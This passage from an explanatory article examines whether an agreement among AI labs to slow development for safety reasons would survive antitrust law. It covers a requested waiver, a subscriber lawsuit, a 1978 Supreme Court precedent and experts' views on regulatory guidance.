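Gan's model has a single lab under a regulator, so the lab's customers can't leave for a competitor. A real lab that served its customers worse would lose revenue to its rivals and have less money for future computing power. Even so, the model suggests that the size of a company's lead is a poor measure of how much safety work it can do.

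### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

A lab would risk less by slowing down if its competitors agreed to do the same. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could look similar. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

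On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Publicly supporting the same idea doesn't by itself prove an agreement, because American law allows competitors to reach similar decisions independently. But the case gives the companies a reason to be cautious about private talks.

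If the companies did make an agreement, a safety motive might not protect it from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument, though they could try to show that a shared safety standard isn't a limit on competition.

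In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which discussions the government considers acceptable. It wouldn't necessarily stop customers from suing, whereas an exemption written into law could. Constantin notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver.

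The fear behind these laws is that a slowdown could benefit the companies that agree to it. Trent calls coordination on the pace of improvement "a cartel with a chaplain", and argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden small companies much more than Anthropic. The objection is serious because an agreement works best when few companies can reach the frontier. Under free entry, newcomers would make up for any slowdown. With three or four leading labs, an agreement could delay dangerous AI, but it could also protect those labs from competition.

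Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the legal problem, because each lab would publish its own data and adopt its own limits. A lab could then see whether its rivals were limiting themselves, without negotiating with them, but it would have no assurance that they would keep doing so. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would provide that assurance without any agreement between competitors, and American antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby for such a law together.
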